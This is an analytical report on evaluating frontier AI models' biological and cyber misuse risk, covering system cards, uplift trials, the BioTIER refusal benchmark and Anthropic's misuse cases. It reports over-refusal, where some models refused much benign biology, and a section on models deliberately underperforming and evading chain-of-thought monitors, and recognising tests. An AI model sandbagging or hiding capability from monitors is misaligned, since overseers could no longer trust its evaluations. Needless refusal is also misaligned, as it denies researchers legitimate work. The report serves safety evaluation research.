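Some of OpenAI's newer tests cannot settle this question yet. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the description of one by Sequitur Research, in which the model carried out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless stand-in organisms. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes without further guidance. OpenAI said it did not yet have a threshold for what counts as concerning uplift. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, so even a very good result would be weak evidence about an amateur working in a garage.

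In another exploratory test, Bio-Probe, the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. The set is small, so a difference of two or three experiments between models could easily be luck.

OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test what GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, would produce about existing and novel threats without specific prompting. The experts concluded that the model was weak at open-ended thinking and at combining known concepts into something new. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could be dangerous.

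The exercise is useful evidence about attackers without specialised knowledge, because OpenAI had told the experts to use minimal, open-ended prompts, as such an attacker might. A skilled team that already had an idea and pressed the model for details might get much more from it. Since OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes help to experts, the exercise supports a rating below Critical less strongly than the experts' reputation might suggest.

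According to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tightened its internal safeguards and security controls once it thought that Astra might be at Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, reports that several weeks of further evidence had led the company to conclude that the model met the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections. A mistaken rating does less harm under this approach because the safeguards do not have to wait for the final test result.

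Anthropic relies more on comparison with its own earlier models. It based its decision about whether Claude Opus 5.5 reached the higher biological threshold largely on the model's similarity to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made its judgement of Mythos 5.1 only "with some uncertainty", so an error about one model can carry over to the next.

The low feasibility scores from the exercises with human teams are better support for the decision on Claude Mythos 5.2, because they do not depend on how Anthropic rated an earlier model.

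Anthropic has no cyber threshold, so it uses its cyber results mostly to decide how to set its classifiers. Opus 5.5 matched or beat both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber test in its system card. Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities, and kept the blocking policy it used for Opus 5. On Claude Fable 5.1, the public counterpart of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lets all users look for flaws in source code but still blocks other dual-use work. Anthropic discloses which activities it restricts, but not what test result would make it restrict more.

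### Why a model may look less capable than it is

A test without safeguards gives a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, more computing or more suitable tools might raise the score. Weak elicitation also makes safeguards look less important, because they appear to prevent little when the model already fails the task without them.

OpenAI suggested ways for SecureBio to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. This is sensible because the developer knows the model best but has an interest in the result. UK AISI / CAISI capped attempts on the simulated network at 100 million tokens, and an attacker who used more might have got further with the same model. Scores can also be wrong because of mistakes, as when OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a medical test, after finding that it had set up the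 evaluation wrongly.

A more difficult possibility is that the model itself deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, the model could underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI stresses that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. The evidence shows that the model can hide an ability when instructed to, not that it did so in the biology or cyber tests.

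GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor and was better at evading monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz therefore wondered whether it had deliberately underperformed in biology, though mainly out of a general worry about such behaviour. Chance or a change in training could also explain slightly lower scores. But when monitors can miss deliberate underperformance, the fact that they detected none is only weak evidence against it. In its August risk report, Anthropic likewise listed a limit of its misalignment analysis: its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

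This behaviour would distort both sides of the comparison and make the model look safer than it is. Underperforming with safeguards off hides some of the model's capability, and refusing more readily because it recognises a test makes the model look better protected than it is. One possible check is further training on the tested skill, of the kind Wallace and colleagues used, because it rewards the model for doing well. Testers with only API access generally cannot do this.

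### Short access and private tests

Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and found the results on multi-step tasks less conclusive than the results on knowledge tests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days after getting access. It then had a week to test the updated versions before it sent OpenAI its final report, four days before the release.

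Even so, those first four days were enough to reveal that the model had almost stopped refusing requests in one task set. Short tests can catch large faults like this, but they are much worse at ruling out subtle ones or finding the best way to elicit a skill that takes many steps.

METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and called its evaluation preliminary. The evaluation studied whether the model sped up AI research, not weapons capability. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this process, but readers cannot see what, if anything, Anthropic changed. The same question about developer edits applies to biological and cyber tests.

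SecureBio's published rules require it to disclose which versions of a model it tested, say publicly if it thinks its access was inadequate, and refuse funding that depends on the results. These rules make an assessment easier to judge, but they don't give SecureBio more time to test or access to a version it wasn't given.

Secrecy also protects the test itself, because a model trained on published answers would get a misleadingly high score. But outsiders cannot check whether a private test is too easy, wrongly marked or unrelated to a real attack. An evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing its scores, methods and exact configurations while keeping the tasks private.

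Versions of closed models without safeguards are even harder to get than the tests. They are dangerous in their own right, so a developer has reason to let very few people use them, and no outsider can repeat the comparison without the developer's consent. With an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, anyone with enough computing power can run a public benchmark such as ExploitBench, remove the model's refusals and run the benchmark again.

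## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much a model would help a person who wants to build a weapon. They randomly assign people to work with a model or with ordinary resources, give both groups the same task and compare how many succeed. Testing a model with its safeguards switched off shows what the model can do, while these trials also test whether people can understand its answers and act on them.

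In one study published in February 2026, beginners with models did far better than beginners without them on biology tasks at a computer. In another study published that month, which took place in a real laboratory, models made no clear difference to whether beginners finished the work.

### How an uplift trial works

People who choose to use a model may differ from people who don't. If the most motivated participants chose the model, researchers might credit it with successes that came from the participants' own effort. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences.

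The comparison group must also work without the model, which is getting harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that participants can use a chatbot at home after hours.

Researchers usually report uplift either as the difference between the two success rates or as a ratio:

*ratio = success rate with the model / success rate without it*

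For rare and disastrous events, the ratio of success rates with and without a model is often more informative than the difference between them. Suppose that 1 untrained person in 1,000 would succeed at a task without a model, and 5 in 1,000 would succeed with one. The difference is only 0.4 percentage points, but the rate is five times as high, so if 1,000 people tried with the model, about five would succeed instead of one.

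The ratio of the assisted group's score to the comparison group's score has a ceiling, because no group can score above 100%. If the comparison group scores 40%, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5. Anthropic set a threshold of 2.8 for one of its trials, which could be reached only if the comparison group scored below about 36%. A ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the two scores used to calculate it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for people alone, the model alone and the two together, along with the ratio and its uncertainty.

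*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. In the largest laboratory trial so far, the group with access to models did slightly worse on the main measure than the group without it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions.

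The five tasks together modelled the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring an amount of RNA. The team used a harmless virus and kept the tasks biologically separate, so nobody made anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to pick their materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

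All participants took a four-hour course on language models before the assignment. The team blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four of that group's 76 members later reported using such tools occasionally, but excluding these four people did not change the conclusions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The other group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers. They were probably still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the trial's harmless tasks were unlikely to trigger refusals. The trial therefore came close to measuring how much mid-2025 models could help without safeguards.

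The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which cover the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
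| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which four people with models and five without achieved. The data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that when success is this rare, one or two lucky participants can change the result substantially. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio of its success rate to the other group's from 0.79 to 1.18. In cell culture, where more than half of the participants succeeded, two more would have raised the ratio only from 1.25 to 1.29.

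Hong and colleagues had expected far more successes. They planned the trial around success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them, while a panel of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The number of people a trial needs depends on the two success rates, *p* and *q*:

*people per group ≈ 8.6 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²*

The factor of 8.6 in the formula corresponds to a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With the planned rates, the formula gives a little over 70 people per group, close to the number the team recruited. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the team would have needed about 350 per group. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect on completion, but it could easily have missed a doubling.

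The secondary results mostly favoured the models. The cell culture result fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked across four tasks.

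After seeing how few people had finished, the team ran an unplanned analysis that combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is a modest benefit, though the range includes no effect.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It argues that such studies cannot rely on statistical significance alone and should also use what observers see. The team behind the larger trial had kept the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models, which made this possible.

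### Wrong advice and the hands-on barrier

Some people took the laboratory result as confirmation that beginners fail for lack of hands-on skill, and that a model communicating mainly through text can do little to help. Several findings fit this view. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The model group also became less convinced that the models were helping between the second week and the eighth.

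Researchers had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, weakened the view further. It focused on molecular cloning. In the first step, which needs no manual skill, participants had to work out on a computer which of the supplied DNA fragments to join, and by what method. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several fragments, only some of which were right.

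Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person used in the last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used the wrong fragments and another four the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41%, compared with 21% by the original count.

The transcripts showed that the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written questions much better.

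If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the cloning task, or 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan may also have been better at lab work.

Bad advice about cloning may also have affected the trial's main result. In the model group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them completed all three core tasks. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the other ten had not completed cloning. In the internet group, five of the nine who produced the virus completed all three tasks. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the models helped with the other core tasks but not with cloning.

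Hands-on skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed anyway. The reanalysis shows that the trial is weak evidence that beginners with better models would fail, but it doesn't show that they would succeed. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The reanalysis doesn't support that claim either, because models of that period often failed to guide beginners through a harmless cloning task.

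A better model may change little if beginners fail because they lack manual skill. But if they fail because the model makes mistakes, each improvement in models removes part of the barrier, and developers have to rely more on safeguards.

### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. They had up to 13 hours for some problems. Those with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They did better than those without on seven of the eight sets.

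On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On a test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. On both tests, beginners with models beat the average score of experts without them (31.0% on the pathogen test), though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. The paper describes beginners with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares *p* / (1 − *p*) in the two groups, where *p* is the success rate. When a model helps, the odds ratio is larger than the ratio of success rates.

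The team randomly assigned only the 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds, who did the long programming and design tasks. Another ten people, from fields such as philosophy and English, answered the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without models. The gains on the short questions are too large for this design to explain, but ten people provide only limited evidence about beginners in general.

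The models often scored higher alone than beginners did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while beginners with models scored 25.3%. The beginners had either failed to get the right answer from the models or gotten it and then decided against it.

People scored higher with models on every set except a long virology design task, where they scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without. The team had given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on. Much of a model's value to a beginner may come from finding the right source, which no one had to do in this task.

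In their written comments, 89.6% of the participants with models did not indicate any trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use. The comments are weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because participants may not have mentioned refusals, and exam questions may seldom trigger them. The study had no group using the same models without safeguards, so it cannot show how much the safeguards prevented.

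### Trials that marked written plans

In the first uplift trials, people wrote plans for a biological attack and experts scored them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial, in which RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

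OpenAI published a larger trial in January 2024, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of the model that answered biology questions directly. RAND's teams used public models that sometimes refused, so safeguards could partly explain a small effect in RAND's trial.

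By 2025 the gains were bigger, and Claude Opus 4 came close to Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. These trials were small, and Zhang and colleagues mention some with only eight to ten participants. Higher scores also did not mean that a plan would work. Even the best plan in an Anthropic trial from early 2025 contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Gupta's team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger planning trial in 2026 with a model that had not yet been released. The 527 non-expert participants worked on hypothetical scenarios in all four CBRN domains. Some used the model to write a plan from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model, and some of them then revised it using the model. At least four experts marked each plan without knowing how its author had written it.

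The team counted uplift as material only if some measure of plan quality improved by at least a tenth of its scale and the gain was statistically significant for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Experts rated the instructions in 69% of the chemical plans written with the model as expert-level, and only the comparison with plans written using ordinary tools showed that there was no material uplift.

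The radiological result raises doubts about frameworks whose thresholds omit radiological weapons, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. Both companies could reply that an attacker with a better plan would still need to obtain radioactive material.

### Why written and laboratory results differ

Participants working at a computer can copy the model's answer and submit it, but in a laboratory they have to carry it out, and a single wrong step can ruin the work. The laboratory trial showed something like this. With a model's help, more people got through nearly every step, but no more of them completed all the core tasks.

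Benchmark questions also describe the problem clearly, whereas participants in the laboratory had to describe their problems themselves. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know how to follow it up. In their trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a picture is often the easiest way to show what went wrong in an experiment.

Another weakness of written plans is that nobody carries them out. Markers estimate how likely a plan is to succeed, and fluent writing may influence their estimates. Zhang and colleagues found that answers written with models were longer and more often used numbered steps.

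### What trials leave open

Laboratory trials are slow. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the 2025 trial, wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The paper appeared six months later, when developers had already replaced the models it described.

Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the results of faster question-based tests. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark cost, and Righetti considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem, so it does not suit open-weight models.

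As a proxy, the laboratory trial was easier than the real task in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. However, they had only 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. An attacker might spend a year on the work and be far more motivated than a student paid by the hour. The trial cannot show which of these differences matter more.

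A trial with beginners cannot measure how much models help experts, who are the focus of thresholds for novel weapons. Experts might gain more than beginners because they can spot bad advice and ask better questions, but they also have less to learn. They are harder to recruit for trials, too.

Even a precise measure of uplift would not directly measure risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future trial found that models made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, presumably because an attacker needs more than skill.

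For a restricted model, the most useful figure is its residual uplift, the help that remains once the safeguards are working. Measuring it and the effect of the safeguards takes three groups:

*residual uplift = success rate with the safeguarded model − success rate without a model*

*uplift prevented = success rate with the unsafeguarded model − success rate with the safeguarded model*

Few trials come close to this. The laboratory trial had no group using the classifiers that protect the public versions, and the computer-based study had no group without safeguards. Gupta and colleagues went further. After the radiological result, the developer trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had caused it and updated the filter around the model. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in any domain. The paper reports this in its conclusion without giving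 scores, and a result below the threshold can still include some uplift.

A laboratory version would be harder to run. If success rates were as low as in the 2025 trial, a trial with three groups would need more than 1,000 people in total to detect a doubling. Harmless tasks also rarely trigger safeguards, so the models with and without safeguards would probably give similar help. Planning trials avoid this problem because the requests are openly about weapons, but they measure only what people can write down.

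## What deployed models refuse, and what reports of misuse show

Researchers can learn little from laboratory trials about what public models refuse, but they can measure it by sending the models hazardous and harmless questions and counting the refusals. Developers can also search their own records for misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research after such a search.

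### Two scores for one safeguard

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 542 biology prompts from SecureBio. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, which fall into three tiers.

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe avoidance: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics | 249 | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
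| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology: harmless topics, some close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

A public model should refuse the 398 prompts in the first two tiers and answer the 144 in the third. The team reports the two results separately:

*refusal score = hazardous prompts refused / 398*

*benign-answer score = benign prompts answered / 144*

A developer can easily raise either score by letting the other fall. A model that refused every prompt would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second. A single combined score would hide this failure, because the model would still have handled 73% of all the prompts correctly.

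The team gave each model every prompt ten times. A block by the developer's filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user asked for. A full answer with a warning counted as an answer, while a reply that gave only general information instead of the requested detail counted as a refusal. The team did not check whether the answers were correct, so a low refusal score shows that a model is permissive but not how much it would help an attacker.

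### The spread across developers

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. The table shows some of the first results.

| Model | Developer | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 80.2% | 95% to 98% |
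| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 67.2% | 98% to 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B | OpenAI | 47.1% | 98% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 45.5% | 98% to 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 5.6% | 98% to 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score and the lowest benign-answer score of all 52 models. It answered about 14 of the 398 hazardous prompts and refused about 34 of the 144 benign ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 did well on the benign prompts mainly because it refused almost nothing.

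Refusal rates also differed widely between models from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the hazardous prompts and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, because Anthropic puts its strongest protections on its most capable models. Among open-weight models, gpt-oss 120B refused the most.

Most of the 52 models answered every prompt about one topic in the most dangerous tier. That topic, which the team doesn't name, accounted for more than 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. A developer that tested only against its own list of dangerous topics could easily miss a gap like this.

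The spread between models also limits what one careful company can achieve. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts, and including prompts answered by any of five other models raised the total only to 388. If someone is willing to switch models, a refusal from Claude protects against them only to the extent that the permissive models give worse answers.

### Safeguards that change after release

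When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on July 2, three had changed substantially since May, and only Claude Opus 4.8 had held steady. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal score rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. None of the benign-answer scores moved by more than about two points, so Google had made Gemini much stricter with little effect on its answers to benign questions, as scored by this test.

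All of Gemini's refusals in May came from the model itself, but by July nearly all came from a filter around it. A developer can add or adjust such a filter at any time without retraining the model, so the results in a system card may soon be out of date.

SecureBio has run the test regularly since October 2026. According to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts (about 54) on October 29 and 56.7% (about 82) on November 5, while its refusal score stayed near 99%. Anthropic said in its next system card that it had continued to reduce false alarms from its classifiers. Over the same month, Grok 4.7's refusal score fell from 88.5% to about 80%.

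Opus 5.5's score of 37.3% in October means that it refused about 63% of the benign tier. It may not have refused most everyday biology questions, because ten of the tier's 24 themes lie close to the boundary, such as biosafety and commonly known facts about bioweapons. If all the themes have similar numbers of prompts, these borderline ones make up about 42% of the tier, so Opus 5.5 must also have refused a good deal of ordinary biology in October. By November it refused 43% of the tier, and the borderline prompts alone could account for nearly all of those refusals.

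These scores come from single, direct questions in English, without jailbreaks or long conversations. The test also cannot show whether a model would have refused a prompt that a filter blocked first, which was the weakness SecureBio found in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### The cost to science, and verified access

Even an accurate filter blocks mostly legitimate questions, because hazardous ones are rare. Suppose users ask a million biology questions, 100 of them hazardous, and a classifier blocks 99% of the hazardous questions and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 hazardous questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones. If it blocked only 0.1% of the legitimate questions, it would still block about 1,000 of them.

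These refusals hinder specialists most. Anthropic relaxed Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, but acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development because the system still diverted dual-use requests. How much useful work such refusals prevent is unknown. Marshall and colleagues plan to study what information the refusals withhold and how that harms researchers' work.

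As a remedy, they propose giving verified scientists access to the middle tier, under the oversight of their institutions. Developers would remove the most dangerous tier from the training data and refuse it to almost everyone. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports a similar proposal for biological data, in which only legitimate scientists could use the datasets most open to misuse.

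Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the public and restricted versions of one closed model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, life scientists and security teams apply for the advanced capabilities through separate verification programmes. A verified virologist and a member of the public can therefore get different responses to the same question from the same weights.

It is easier to verify who a user is than what they intend. Marshall and colleagues list other difficulties, including shared passwords, forged credentials and uneven oversight between institutions. A strict programme may also exclude a capable scientist at a small college that lacks the paperwork. Approved users' accounts are also more attractive to steal because they have fewer restrictions.

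### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users in its five biology cases were working scientists.

| Research | What Claude and its safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Classifiers blocked a grant application, but Claude later helped edit related research papers |
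| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Classifiers on the stronger models confined the researcher to two weaker ones for several weeks |
| Immune evasion in orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Venom peptides, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Claude helped, largely without interruption |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Claude helped, largely without interruption |

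In the last three cases, Claude gave the help and Anthropic banned the accounts afterwards, although newspaper headlines said that Anthropic had "blocked" these efforts. The chikungunya request came through a platform that resold access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's operator regained access within days of the ban and changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models.

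The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two models that refused fewer than half of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. The safeguards made the models' help worse but did not stop it. Anthropic judged that the models mainly gave clerical help, such as assistance with data analysis and study design.

In the venom and toxin cases, the classifiers worked as Anthropic designed them to. They are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, but these users were trained scientists working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The company runs such a programme and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Marshall and colleagues reached a similar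 one from their refusal tests.

### What the cases reveal about intent

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, but it had several reasons for suspicion. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep descriptions of the agents vague in progress reports, and users had disguised their locations. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

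The weight of each sign depends on how much more common it is in weapons work than in ordinary research:

*odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the work is for a weapon / chance of it if the work is legitimate)*

Scientists in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude have to disguise their location to use it, whatever they are working on. For them, the ratio in brackets is close to 1, so the disguise barely changes the odds. The request for vague descriptions is more suspicious, though a researcher might also want to protect unpublished results.

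Outside experts read the cases very differently. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also saw evidence of bad actors trying to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

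Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious in an interview with Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*). Koblentz pointed out that the pathogens are current public health threats and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. To judge whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme. Another expert, who spoke anonymously, thought the cases could involve legitimate scientists seeking the same help as their American and European colleagues.

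The published evidence fits the cautious reading better. Weber and Monarez reviewed Anthropic's account before its release, but the account does not identify a weapons programme. Anthropic also withheld the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot make the checks that Koblentz described.

Anthropic chose the five cases because they were notable, so they do not represent typical use. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips describes them all as potentially concerning in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, but Anthropic says most were ordinary civilian science.

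None of the five cases involved an untrained person, the kind of user biological safeguards are mainly meant to stop. Such users may be rare, the safeguards may deter them, or Anthropic may not have found them. A search that starts from state institutions would be unlikely to find an amateur working alone.

Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching and publishing the cases but wrote, in a post that Gounder quotes, that these efforts were voluntary. He argued in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

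### Models that no developer can watch

Anthropic could investigate these cases because the requests passed through its systems. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't see their requests, so researchers have to test how the model would respond to them.

The 2026 pilot of a counter-terrorism benchmark included nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Outsiders had modified two of the models to remove their refusals, and these two complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model objected to the request but then gave the content anyway. A tester who read only the start of each response could therefore have put the refusal rate at 72%.

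The unmodified models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, even though the major developers' frameworks have no threshold for bombs. They complied with about two-thirds of requests in areas such as operational security. Overall, the models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Anyone can make that claim, which is an argument for checking credentials before giving sensitive help.

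The results for the modified models come from only two systems, with roughly 90 responses each. They are good evidence that the limits were almost gone, but they do not show that every answer was accurate, and removing refusals can make a model less capable. The benchmark also compared open and closed models in their original form, and neither type was consistently safer. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

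### Undetected misuse and missing comparisons

The number of cases a developer reports depends on how well it looks:

*cases found = cases that occurred × share detected*

Five reported cases could be half of all misuse or 1% of it. A rise to ten the next year could mean that misuse had doubled or that detection had improved. Monitoring also has gaps, such as the one in Anthropic's checks on contractors' conversations. The platform in the chikungunya case used a service that kept no record of what users wrote.

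Anthropic found almost no misuse of its Fable and Mythos models in the period it studied, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is consistent with successful safeguards, but there had also been less opportunity for misuse, because Fable 5 had been available only since June and Anthropic restricts who can use Mythos.

A developer's records also can't show what would have happened without the safeguard. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which other model received the requests Claude refused, or whether that model answered them. The refusals may have slowed the research, or only added a few days of programming for the platform's operator. The effect of Claude's help is also uncertain, because a virologist who gets a grant application in an hour might otherwise have written it in a few weeks.

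Developers could learn more by comparing records, since one company might then see whether a user it served had already been refused the same request elsewhere. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with the other AI companies affected. Even with such exchanges, developers would not see what a user did after moving to a downloaded model.
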